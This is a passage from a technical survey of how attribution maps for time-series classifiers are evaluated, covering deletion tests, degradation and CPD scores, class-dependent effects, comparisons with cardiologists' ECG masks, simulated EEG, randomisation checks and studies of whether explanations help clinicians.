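Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, argued that the usual test misleads on time series because it deletes only the top-ranked readings. If the replacement value pushes the series out of distribution, the prediction collapses no matter which readings are replaced. The remedy is to run the test twice, deleting the most important readings first and then, on a fresh copy, the least important first. Suppose the predicted probability starts at 1 and changes as follows under two replacement rules.

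| Steps of deletion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild rule, most important first | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.275 |
| Mild rule, least important first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Harsh rule, most important first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harsh rule, least important first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who looked only at the most-important-first rows would prefer the harsh rule. The degradation score averages the gap between the two orders over $m$ steps:

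$$\mathrm{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i - M_i\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the probability after $i$ steps of deleting the least important readings first, and $M_i$ is the probability after $i$ steps of deleting the most important first. The mild rule scores 0.525 and the harsh one scores 0. A negative score means the map has the order backwards, which the usual test can't distinguish from a merely bad map.

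The recent electrocardiogram study *Signal or noise?* shows why the second order matters. It applied 12 attribution methods to 90 convolutional networks. When it altered the 30% of the input that each method ranked highest, AUROC fell to about 0.50 for SmoothGrad but only to 0.92 for GradCAM, which marks broad stretches of the signal. SmoothGrad may have found the readings that matter, but altering many scattered points also breaks up the shape of every heartbeat. The fall in AUROC alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

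*A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) extended the work to 23 replacement rules, 12 attribution methods and five network architectures. It weights early gaps between the curves more heavily, with a factor of $((n-i+1)/n)^3$ at step $i$ of $n$. In a test of ten steps, the fifth step counts about a fifth as much as the first. The Perturbation Effect Size is the share of windows with a positive score minus the share with a negative one. The paper's new index is the harmonic mean of the weighted measure and the Perturbation Effect Size, so it is high only if the gap is both large and consistent.

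They rank the methods under every replacement rule and average the ranks, weighting each rule by the square of the best index any method achieved with it. In their worked example, Feature Ablation, a form of occlusion, ranks first under uniform noise with an index of 0.049, and Integrated Gradients ranks first under replacement by the sample mean with 0.451. Uniform noise therefore gets almost no weight, and Integrated Gradients ranks first overall with an average rank of 1.02. No replacement rule and no attribution method was best on every dataset and architecture.

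The weighting keeps replacement rules under which every method does poorly from distorting the average, but it is partly circular. A rule gets more weight when some method does well under it, and a method can do well because it uses the same replacement value as the rule. They share a value, for example, when Integrated Gradients uses the mean as its baseline and the test replaces deleted inputs with the mean.

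### Preparing the model for damaged series

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, trained models on partly noised series so that inputs in the deletion test would not be out of distribution. During training, they replaced random blocks of one to seven steps with standard normal noise, covering up to 80% of a series, and they used the same noise in the test.

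They deleted the most important readings first and measured the area under the curve of the relative fall in predicted probability. The table gives this area (higher is better) for some of their methods on FordA recordings and electrocardiograms (ECG).

| Network and data | Random ranking | KernelSHAP | Integrated Gradients | Sampled Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, FordA | 0.181 | 0.207 | 0.364 | 0.380 |
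| Recurrent, ECG | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.326 | 0.348 |
| Convolutional, FordA | 0.214 | 0.247 | 0.485 | 0.499 |
| Convolutional, ECG | 0.047 | 0.025 | 0.313 | 0.341 |
| Transformer, FordA | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.650 |
| Transformer, ECG | 0.156 | 0.150 | 0.581 | 0.619 |

Sampled Shapley values were best or tied for best in eight of nine combinations, including those from a third, artificial dataset. The exception was the convolutional network on ECG, where DeepLiftShap scored 0.465. KernelSHAP was last in all nine and worse than a random ranking in four, which contradicts Schlegel and Keim's recommendation. With hundreds of readings, KernelSHAP's sampled estimates may be mostly noise. A test that overwrites whole stretches could hide this, for the reason given above.

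Turbé and colleagues also tested whether a reading with 10% of the total score accounts for 10% of the prediction. They deleted readings holding a given share of the positive scores and compared that share with the fall in probability. The two did not match for any method, so they advise treating the scores as a ranking. Interactions between readings could be one reason. Integrated Gradients scores add up to the change in the model's output when every reading is set to its baseline, but the scores for half of the readings need not add up to the change when only that half is.

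Their training procedure only helps someone who can still train the model, an objection Šimić and colleagues raise because analysts often have to explain a network already in use. Training on damaged series probably also changes what a network relies on, because it learns to use whichever readings remain.

Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), at University College Dublin, test explanations on models other than the one being explained. In *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification*, they train a committee of accurate "referee" classifiers on the original data, overwrite the readings that an explanation marks as important, and measure how far the referees' accuracy falls. They use four replacement strategies, which insert either constants or Gaussian noise, computed from either the same time step or the whole dataset. The doctoral thesis *Robust Evaluation of Attribution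 Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification* (2025) reports that the resulting score agrees closely with the known locations of important readings in artificial data.

This design tests how informative the marked readings are to classifiers in general, rather than which readings the explained classifier uses. In the pump example from the first section, the classifier uses only minute 23 of a five-minute fault. Deleting minute 23 would disable that classifier but barely affect referees that also use the other four minutes. The committee would therefore score a map of the whole fault above the faithful one. The design's agreement with known locations is what one would expect from such a measure.

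### Effects that cancel

Jang and colleagues found that deleting many readings at once can hide strong effects that cancel out. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.6. One map highlights two strong readings, which contribute +0.3 and −0.3. Another highlights two weak ones, which contribute +0.1 each. If these contributions add, deleting the strong pair leaves the probability at 0.6, while deleting the weak pair lowers it to 0.4, so the test favors the map that missed the strong readings.

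| | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After deleting one reading | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| After deleting both | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Change from start to end | 0 | 0.2 |
| Sum of the changes at each step | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The ordinary test prefers the weak pair. Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD) deletes the readings one by one, from the largest absolute score down, and adds up the sizes of the changes, so it prefers the strong pair:

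$$\mathrm{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big\lVert f(x^{\uparrow}_k) - f(x^{\uparrow}_{k+1})\big\rVert_1$$

Here $x^{\uparrow}_k$ is the window without its $k$ highest-ranked readings. The published formula sums over the probabilities of all classes, which doubles the numbers for a two-class model, to 1.2 and 0.4 in the example. Cumulative Prediction Preservation (CPP) does the same starting from the lowest-ranked readings, and a smaller total is better.

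On hospital data, the ranking of the methods depends on the metric. The next table shows results for a recurrent network that predicts death in intensive care, with deleted readings set to zero. The middle column gives the share of predictions that stay the same when the test deletes the top 10% of readings at once.

| Method | Predictions unchanged (lower is better) | CPD over 50 readings (higher is better) |
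|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 85.5% | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 93.0% | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients, unsigned | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 97.5% | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 98.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |

When readings are deleted all at once, Extrmask beats unsigned Integrated Gradients, but signed Integrated Gradients beats both. The signed ranking deletes only readings that support the prediction, so their effects don't cancel against those of readings that oppose it. Zhao and colleagues saw the same advantage for signed scores with TempShap. Under CPD, unsigned Integrated Gradients is well ahead of all three mask methods. Jang and colleagues explain that mask methods tend to give a score of zero to readings that oppose the prediction. The CPP results support this, because deleting the readings that these methods scored as unimportant still changed the output.

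Deleting the readings with positive attributions together suits an engineer who wants to know which readings support an alarm, while CPD suits someone who wants to find every reading that moves the output in either direction.

### Putting CPD to the test

CPD still needs a replacement value, and its results depend on the value chosen. Using averages instead of zeros lowers the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.342 to 0.172. TIMING's lead over Integrated Gradients shrinks from 0.024 to 0.005, which is less than the standard error of 0.011.

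Replacing readings with zeros also suits both methods, because both compute their scores relative to zero. *Back to the Baseline* proved for linear models that the replacement rule determines which method scores best. For example, let $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$. Replacing $x_1$ with 0 lowers the output by 2 and replacing $x_2$ with 0 lowers it by 3, so the best ranking puts $x_2$ first. Replacing $x_1$ with 2 raises the output by 2 and replacing $x_2$ with 2 lowers it by 1, so the best ranking by size of change puts $x_1$ first. In both cases, Integrated Gradients gives the best ranking when its baseline is the replacement value.

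The order of deletion can also inflate CPD. Jang and colleagues warn that alternating positive and negative readings raises the score when the output saturates. Suppose an alarm's output starts at 0.5 and must stay between 0 and 1. Four readings contribute +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Deleting both positive readings first takes the output through 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0.5, a total change of 1. Alternating them takes it through 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, a total change of 2. All four scores have the same size, so ranking readings by size permits either order.

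Deleting single cells reintroduces the redundancy that Leung and colleagues tried to remove. CPD may also partly measure how the network reacts to the spikes that isolated zeros create. Because CPD sums absolute changes, random jitter in the output doesn't cancel out. Scoring a random ranking would show how much of each score is jitter, but the main comparison on the hospital data, which covers 14 methods, doesn't include one.

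The two hospital studies show the effect of the deletion rule most clearly. Both explained a one-layer recurrent network that predicts mortality from 48 hours of intensive-care data, and both marked 50 readings per patient. Leung and colleagues overwrote everything after a marked reading and found an AUC drop of 0.099 for WinIT and 0.020 for Integrated Gradients. Jang and colleagues wrote zeros into single cells and found a CPD of 0.020 for WinIT and 0.342 for Integrated Gradients. The best method in one study was among the worst in the other, and WinIT and Integrated Gradients each did well under the deletion rule that resembles its own way of removing a reading.

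Artificial data let researchers compare attributions with the known locations of the relevant inputs. Jang and colleagues report the areas under the precision and recall curves alongside CPD on the Switch-Feature data, where the relevant variable changes with a hidden state.

| Method | Precision | Recall | CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.970 | 0.851 | 0.158 |
| Extrmask | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.174 |
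| Integrated Gradients | 0.918 | 0.433 | 0.196 |
| TIMING | 0.926 | 0.434 | 0.208 |

The methods that locate the signal best have the lowest CPD here. Jang and colleagues conclude that these methods trade some faithfulness to the model for a better map of the signal. Ties in nearly binary masks may also lower CPD, because tied cells are deleted in an arbitrary order. On the State data, LIME and DeepLIFT had both high precision (0.944 and 0.926) and high CPD (0.163 and 0.162), so the trade-off isn't universal.

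### When the test works for only one class

The recurring counts of Schlegel and Keim already suggested another failure that averages over all windows can hide. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* examined it on FordA, FordB and two other real datasets, with two networks, five attribution methods and six replacement strategies besides the constants mentioned earlier. It deleted readings in steps of 2% of the series, up to 50%, and computed the degradation score for 300 series per class.

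On FordB, with the network InceptionTime, occlusion had clearly positive scores for one class. For the other class, the scores stayed close to zero under every named strategy. The paper therefore subtracts a penalty for the gap between classes. With two classes and full penalty strength, the adjusted score is

$$\mathrm{DS}_c = \overline{\mathrm{DS}} - \tfrac12\left|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1 - \overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\right|$$

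When both classes have the same number of series, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores. On FordA, with the same network and zeros as replacements, occlusion has an average score of 0.205 and an adjusted score of −0.001, so it scored about 0 on one class and about 0.41 on the other.

The paper's explanation is that a classifier may associate the replacement value with one class. If the network associates flat stretches with a healthy machine, flattening parts of a healthy recording can only reinforce the prediction, even if the attribution map is perfect. The strategies with the best average scores often had the largest gaps between classes. This is also a problem for the weighting by Šimić and colleagues, which favours replacement rules with high scores. Their consistency measure does little to correct it, because it counts a score barely above zero as much as a large one.

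Among the constants, 0.5 often worked best on the Ford data, while negative values generally gave negative adjusted scores. The paper recommends reporting results by class and using several replacements that push predictions towards different classes. An analyst can find these by running the model on a series overwritten entirely with each candidate. If the model assigns that series to the class under study, the analyst needs another replacement value.

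### Deletion against known locations

Scores in a deletion test could also differ between classes because a method really does explain one class better than another. Baer and colleagues examined this on the eight artificial datasets from the previous section, where they could compare deletion results with the known locations of the important inputs. They computed degradation scores for the same two networks (ResNet and InceptionTime) and the same three methods (the gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion). Each dataset had 1,000 training and 300 test series. Both networks were at least 90% accurate on every dataset, except that InceptionTime reached only 72% on pulses of different heights.

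The replacement was either zero, which is the series mean after standardisation, or fresh noise from the background distribution. They overwrote one step at a time until they had replaced as many steps as the pattern contained. This was 60 steps in the datasets that vary the height, and 30 steps for one class and 60 for the other in those that vary the length.

As the previous section noted, when explanations were compared with the known locations of the patterns, the class with the taller or longer pattern scored higher in seven of eight datasets, all except level shifts of different lengths. In deletion tests, the class with the lower or shorter pattern scored higher in six. The two tests gave the higher score to different classes in five datasets. For example, when occlusion was used to explain ResNet on sine waves of different heights, the corrected AUPRC was 0.31 for the low wave and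 0.68 for the high one, but the degradation score with zeros was 0.56 for the low wave and 0.23 for the high one.

The weak correlations between the two measures, mentioned in the first section, are averages over single series. The correlation was lowest for low sine waves (−0.18) and highest for long sine waves (0.291). For short sine waves, it was slightly negative.

However, averaging over both networks hides an important difference. The next table shows the published degradation scores for the six datasets without level shifts, averaged over the three methods and two replacements. In each pair, the class with the lower or shorter pattern comes first.

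| Classes differ in | Pattern | ResNet | InceptionTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Pulse | 0.54, −0.08 | 0.27, 0.02 |
| Height | Sine wave | 0.50, 0.07 | 0.37, 0.43 |
| Height | Ramp | 0.43, −0.04 | 0.14, 0.41 |
| Length | Pulse | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.12, 0.42 |
| Length | Sine wave | 0.56, −0.01 | 0.26, 0.34 |
| Length | Ramp | 0.17, −0.08 | 0.16, 0.14 |

Deletion scores are better for the lower or shorter pattern in all six datasets for ResNet but in only two for InceptionTime. In the other four, the same class has the better InceptionTime explanations whether they are scored by deletion or against the known locations. Much of the contradiction therefore comes from ResNet, although both networks were trained on the same data.

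This result has several possible explanations. ResNet may assign damaged series to the taller or longer class by default, which would leave their scores near zero whichever map is used. Longer patterns are also more redundant, so a network can stay confident until most of the pattern has been deleted. Scoring maps against the known locations may also be misleading, since it assumes that a good map covers the whole pattern.

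Both measures were low for level shifts. Baer and colleagues suspect that attribution methods mark mainly the edges of a shift. If so, the map overlaps with only a few of the 30 or 60 steps labeled as ground truth, so its AUPRC is low. Deleting an edge by replacing the first raised step with the series mean also leaves a jump immediately after it, because the mean lies between the raised level and the background. A network that detects jumps finds this one instead, so its prediction hardly changes even though the map was right.

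A degradation score near zero can have several causes, and plotting the two deletion curves separately for each class helps to distinguish them. If both curves stay near the original probability, the replacement probably resembles the predicted class, or the remaining readings are enough to support it. If both drop sharply at the start, the altered series are probably out of distribution. If they fall together gradually, the ranking is no better than chance, at least under that replacement rule.

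## Checks against experts, repeated training and users

The result of a deletion test depends on the value that replaces the deleted readings. Other checks leave the recording unchanged. Researchers can compare an attribution map with the part of the signal that a specialist would inspect, retrain the network or scramble its weights to see whether the map changes, or measure what people do with the map.

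### Heart recordings and the cardiologist's rules

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) are useful for comparing attributions with specialists' judgment because medical guidelines state which part of a heartbeat decides a diagnosis. Each beat begins with a small P wave, continues with the tall, narrow QRS complex, whose highest point is the R peak, and ends with the T wave. A bundle branch block delays the signal to one of the lower heart chambers and widens the QRS complex. Ischemia, a shortage of blood in the heart muscle, raises or lowers the normally flat ST segment between the QRS complex and the T wave. In an atrioventricular (AV) block, the PR interval, measured from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex, can exceed 200 milliseconds.

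Queen and colleagues tested TimeX on one-second ECG windows from 47 people. A transformer learned to separate normal beats from left and right bundle branch blocks, and software marked the QRS complexes as the cells an explanation should highlight. On the abnormal windows, TimeX reached an AUPRC of 0.472, compared with 0.418 for Integrated Gradients, 0.328 for Dynamask and 0.305 for WinIT. The paper gives no chance score for these data. A QRS complex widened by a bundle branch block lasts at least 120 milliseconds of the one-second window, so random attributions would probably score between 0.12 and 0.25, depending on how many beats fall into a window.

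In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) found that these two conditions make an easy test. They trained one convolutional network for each of four conditions on PTB-XL, a public collection of about 21,800 recordings, and applied 13 gradient-based methods to the patients the networks had correctly identified. Cardiologists validated masks that mark the decisive part of the beat. Coverage is the share of a map's positive scores that falls inside the mask, rescaled so that random scores get 0% and a map entirely inside the mask gets 100%. For ischemia, Integrated Gradients put 29.0% of its scores inside the mask, compared with 38.1% for random scores, so its coverage is (29.0 − 38.1)/(100 − 38.1), or about −15%.

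The table shows some of the results. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network one layer at a time and divides each neuron's share among its inputs.

| Map | Correlation with signal size | AV block | Ischemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal size alone | 1.00 | −33.1% | −4.8% | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.69 | −9.0% | −14.6% | 94.4% | 71.5% |
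| LRP | 0.67 | 24.9% | −54.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% |
| Gradient times input | 0.57 | 34.7% | 15.5% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Plain gradient | 0.07 | 45.4% | −8.6% | 53.1% | 55.3% |
| LRP with SIGN | 0.16 | 56.7% | 41.5% | 80.9% | 63.7% |

The method in the first row copies the size of the signal and doesn't use the network. It still beats chance on both bundle branch blocks, because the QRS complex is the tallest part of the beat. Queen and colleagues tested these same conditions, so part of any method's score in their tests may come from following the height of the signal.

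Integrated Gradients and similar methods give low scores to readings near the replacement value, which is usually zero. This is a problem for ischemia, which shows up in the ST segment, where readings lie close to zero. The SIGN correction, which uses only the sign of a reading, raised the share of LRP's scores in the ST segment from 4.6% to 63.8%. Using an aligned healthy beat as the replacement value might also help.

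Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition. Gumpfer and colleagues point out that one network cannot account for coverage of both 4.6% and 63.8%. At most one of those maps can describe what the network relied on, but coverage doesn't show which one. The masks also apply to all 12 leads, the simultaneous views of the heart that an ECG records, so a map gets full credit for marking the right moment in an uninformative lead.

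Scoring an attribution map against an expert's mask can penalise a faithful map when the diagnostic rule concerns duration. A network could measure a long PR interval from its two ends, and its map would then leave the middle of the interval blank. *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* (Wagner, Mehari and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar limit for left bundle branch block. A separate test on the networks' internal layers indicated that the networks used QRS width, but the researchers found it difficult to judge its role from an attribution map.

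### Abnormal beats and wave heights

The size of the marked region also affects which method looks best. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022) used recordings with every beat labelled. Their convolutional network classified eight-second signals by whether they contained a premature beat. For each recording, they selected as many top-scored points as there were points in the abnormal beats, then divided the number of points in both sets by the number in either. Grad-CAM averaged 0.485, Integrated Gradients 0.224, KernelSHAP 0.116 and random scores 0.109, which correspond to roughly 65%, 37%, 21% and 20% of the selected points lying in an abnormal beat.

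Grad-CAM weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients and stretches the result to the length of the input, so it highlights broad segments. This suits a target as wide as a heartbeat. When Suh and colleagues checked only whether the highest score fell in an abnormal beat, Integrated Gradients nearly caught up with Grad-CAM, at 68% against 70%, while random scores reached 19%.

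Wagner and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on PTB-XL to output the height of the P wave, the R peak or the T wave in each lead, which gave six experiments. A network that predicts the height of a P wave has to use that wave or something correlated with it. Yet Integrated Gradients, LRP and Grad-CAM gave the most weight to the R peak, even for networks that predicted another wave. According to the paper's text, only the plain gradient peaked around the predicted wave in all six experiments. This contradicts the caption of the figure with these results, according to which all methods gave the QRS complex more relevance than the predicted wave.

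The expected answer is also uncertain. Wagner and colleagues concede that a network might use the R peak to find its place in the beat, in which case credit for that peak would be faithful. They also measured how much of each map fell in the correct lead. A map spread evenly over the 12 leads would score 8%. Scores were lower for the six limb leads than for the chest leads. Four of the limb leads are combinations of the other two, so a network can obtain the same wave from several leads.

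### When the network and the expert look in different places

Comparing an attribution map with an expert's mask measures localisation, but an accurate network can ignore the region that the expert would inspect. Suppose that most patients with bundle branch block come from one hospital, whose machines leave a brief spike at the start of each recording. A network could classify these data well by learning the spike. A faithful map would mark the spike and get a coverage score near zero, while a map that followed the height of the signal would mark the QRS complex, score well and reassure the cardiologist.

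In *An empirical comparison of deep learning explainability approaches for EEG*, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal (2023) describe earlier work on networks that detected disturbances of balance from electrical activity at the scalp (EEG). The networks learned from artefacts in the recordings if the researchers did not treat these first. An attribution map can suggest this kind of problem, but Gumpfer and colleagues note that when all methods point outside the expected region, coverage cannot show whether the model uses a shortcut or the methods share a bias. Removing the suspected artefact and measuring the network's accuracy again is a more direct test.

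Results on hospital records show the gap between the two standards. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) explained networks that predict death, readmission and long stays from 48 hours of intensive-care data. They compared the top-scored cells with readings that a standard scale of organ failure rates as severe, and ran a deletion test that replaced readings with the patient's nearest value in time. The table gives averages over the tasks for one of their five networks, a pretrained transformer. Their own method, TI-SAE, learns a dictionary of recurring patterns from the network's internal activations.

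| Method | AUPRC for severe readings | Deletion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| WinIT | 0.280 | 0.030 |
| TI-SAE | 0.255 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.229 | 0.051 |
| Random | 0.190 | 0.003 |

WinIT agrees best with the severity scale and has the lowest deletion score of the three methods. All the AUPRC values are close to chance, but this does not necessarily mean that the maps are poor. If a network predicts that a patient will survive, a faithful explanation may point to normal readings, which are scored as errors when the reference is a list of severe readings.

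Knowledge of the physics can replace an expert's mask when the data come from machines or the climate, but the resulting checks are usually looser. In Hertel and colleagues' electricity forecasts, for example, the attribution scores for sunshine had the expected direction, but that does not show whether any individual reading got the right score. Queen and colleagues included simulated boilers with a faulty valve but used them only in a deletion test.

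### Brain recordings with simulated sources

No one knows exactly which moments of a real EEG carry the information, so Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal simulated the recordings. Their software placed sources inside a model of the head, projected the signals onto 62 sensors and added noise. They trained separate convolutional networks to recognise brief waves, bursts of different frequencies and the location of a source. With the strongest signal, each network classified at least 98% of the test recordings correctly. With the weakest, accuracy fell to 74% for the waves and 42% for the bursts (25% by guessing), and 72% for location (50% by guessing).

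The researchers compared 12 methods. For the brief waves, DeepLIFT placed the largest share of its scores in the right part of the window, followed by LRP and gradient times input. The waves last about 50 to 100 milliseconds in a one-second recording, so a map spread evenly over time would place only 5% to 10% of its scores there. Grad-CAM did badly on timing, because pooling shortens the series before it reaches the last convolutional layer, but it was among the best at finding the right sensors.

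LRP and gradient times input probably benefit from this design, because the informative events are deflections of the signal and the simulation has nothing like the flat ST segment on which LRP failed.

### Repeating the explanation

An explanation is hard to act on if it changes when nothing relevant has changed. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* tests for this problem on five datasets with one variable each, including electricity demand and heart recordings. The researchers placed each window in a larger table with three extra variables and two-thirds more time steps, all filled with noise. They put the real readings at the start, in the middle or at the end, as if a monitoring window were sliding past them. They then trained an LSTM, a TCN and a transformer on all three placements.

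They then used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare how a method ranked the same readings in different placements. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They also measured recall, the share of the real readings that were among the top-ranked cells. Random scores would get a recall of 15% if the number of selected cells equals the number of real readings. The table shows four of the 45 combinations. Permutation and ablation both alter inputs and record the change in output.

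| Data and network | Method | Kendall's $\tau$ | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power demand, LSTM | Permutation | 0.94 | 0–4% |
| Wine, transformer | Ablation | −0.11 | 95–96% |
| Mote sensors, LSTM | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 32–36% |
| Mote sensors, TCN | Integrated Gradients | 0.06 | 30–38% |

In the first row, the method is almost perfectly consistent but misses nearly all the real readings. The researchers attribute the LSTM's consistency to high scores for the last time steps, regardless of where the real readings are. In the second row, the method finds the real readings almost every time but orders them differently in each placement. This inconsistency is less worrying because the order may be arbitrary if many readings carry the same information. The study reports no classification accuracy, so some low recall values could also come from networks that learned the task badly.

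Permutation also commonly gets a recall of 25% or slightly more. A method would get this recall if it chose the right time steps but scored all four variables there equally, the weakness Ismail and colleagues had found in their benchmark.

The researchers also swapped the informative variable with one of the noise variables and trained new networks. The order of the variables carries no meaning, so the scores should move with the variable. For Integrated Gradients, $\tau$ between the original and swapped versions was 0.70 to 0.97 with the LSTM, 0.07 to 0.25 with the TCN and 0.12 to 0.45 with the transformer. The swap may not be the cause of the disagreement, because two networks can make the same predictions from different readings, as the rewritten forecaster showed, and faithful explanations of them would then disagree. Training two networks on the same unswapped data would have shown how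 much disagreement comes from retraining alone.

Explanation methods that involve training add variation of their own. Yeo and colleagues retrained the part of TI-SAE that selects the patterns behind each prediction, keeping the dictionary fixed. The two selections of 64 patterns had about 53 in common (a Jaccard overlap of 0.708). When they retrained the whole pipeline, matched patterns shared 77% of their variables.

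Li and colleagues judge maps by smoothness. On weather data, their measure of jumps between neighbouring cells of the lag-by-horizon map was 0.474 for TimeSHAP, whose map they describe as fragmented and noisy, and 0.010 for their own NVExplain. But NVExplain's formula makes the scores decay smoothly regardless of the model, and a map with the same score everywhere would do even better on this measure because it has no jumps.

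None of these experiments directly tests the effect of small measurement noise. Suppose a model outputs the lower of two readings, 1.00 and 1.01. With a replacement value of 0, Integrated Gradients gives $(1, 0)$. If noise raises the first reading to 1.02, the output rises only to 1.01, but the scores become $(0, 1.01)$. The Shapley values barely change, from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.505, 0.505)$. Integrated Gradients correctly identifies the reading that sets the output both times, but an operator who saw only one set of scores might blame the wrong sensor. An analyst can check for such cases by recomputing the scores a few dozen times with added noise the size of the sensor's error, and then report only the findings that persist.

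### Randomised networks

An explanation should change when the network loses what it has learned. To check this, researchers give the network random weights, or train it on shuffled labels, and compare the new attribution map with the original. If the two are nearly the same, the map mostly reflects the input or the architecture.

In the simulated EEG study, maps from the plain gradient, the most common method in the EEG papers the researchers reviewed, changed little after either kind of randomisation. Maps from DeepLIFT, LRP, gradient times input and Grad-CAM changed much more. The researchers cite an earlier study of images in which the plain gradient was one of only two methods to pass. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a random number generator would also pass.

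The next table sets this check beside the three heart studies. The LRP settings differ between studies.

| Method | Lowest coverage over four heart conditions (chance 0%) | Overlap with abnormal beats (chance 0.109) | Highest scores at the right wave | Changes when the network is randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −8.6% | 0.190 | Yes, according to the text | Little |
| Integrated Gradients | −14.6% | 0.224 | No | Not tested |
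| LRP | −54.0% | 0.138 | No | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Not tested | 0.219 | Not tested | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Not tested | 0.485 | No | Yes |

No method does well in all of these studies. Suh and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM, Wagner and colleagues the plain gradient, Sujatha Ravindran and Contreras-Vidal DeepLIFT or LRP, and Gumpfer and colleagues the SIGN variants. All four groups explained convolutional networks, so the broad type of network doesn't explain why they disagree. The targets differ more, ranging from whole beats to brief waves and flat segments. An analyst who adopts one of these recommendations should check that the signal of interest resembles the one in that study.

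### Do explanations help people?

Gumpfer and colleagues write that few studies on explaining ECGs and other time series have users evaluate the explanations, and that most rely on technical measures or on looking at maps. There is therefore little evidence on whether people make better decisions with these explanations.

Experiments with images offer the closest comparison, and their results are discouraging. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) finds that saliency maps rarely made people better at classifying images. In harder tasks, they helped only against a baseline as weak as random guessing. Specialists did not generally benefit either, and in one experiment maps did not help experts classify sonar images of mines. In another, maps made people worse at a very difficult task with deliberately misleading images.

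The review is more positive about tasks that ask where something is, because a saliency map can show the location. By analogy, a map might help a technician find a brief abnormal stretch in a day of sensor readings, even if it did not help with the diagnosis. This prediction still needs to be tested on time series.

Yeo and colleagues had four clinicians rate the plausibility of 30 concept labels from the TI-SAE dictionary, and the average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The clinicians also compared two explanations for each of 50 cases, both written by a language model, one from TI-SAE's concepts and the other from the cells Integrated Gradients scored highest. Most clinicians preferred the TI-SAE version for its reasoning and for how easily they could act on it, and the two were nearly tied on faithfulness. A second language model, acting as judge, preferred the TI-SAE version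 by 33 to 15 on reasoning, with two ties, and by 32 to 18 on ease of action. A judge with no preference would produce a split at least as uneven as 32 to 18 about 6% of the time.

These are ratings of text, and the main results don't measure diagnoses, treatment choices or reaction times. A reader can't tell from the text whether an explanation is faithful to the network. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can write a fluent explanation from any source. When they removed the concept labels, TI-SAE's clear advantage disappeared, so much of the preference came from the labels rather than the choice of readings.

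Reports from systems in use mostly describe the developers' own experience. TimeSHAP's scores helped reveal a defect in a bank's fraud detector. That finding is useful for an audit, but it is a single case reported by the method's developers, and it does not show whether analysts who see the scores catch more fraud or clear innocent clients faster.

The same gap exists for alerts, since the DeltaSHAP and datacentre results described earlier do not include decisions by doctors or operators. A trial could give some clinicians the alert alone, others the alert with its explanation, and a third group the alert with a plausible but unrelated explanation, then compare their decisions. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether any benefit comes from the content of the explanation. The trial should include false alarms, because a convincing heat map could make a clinician less likely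 to dismiss one.
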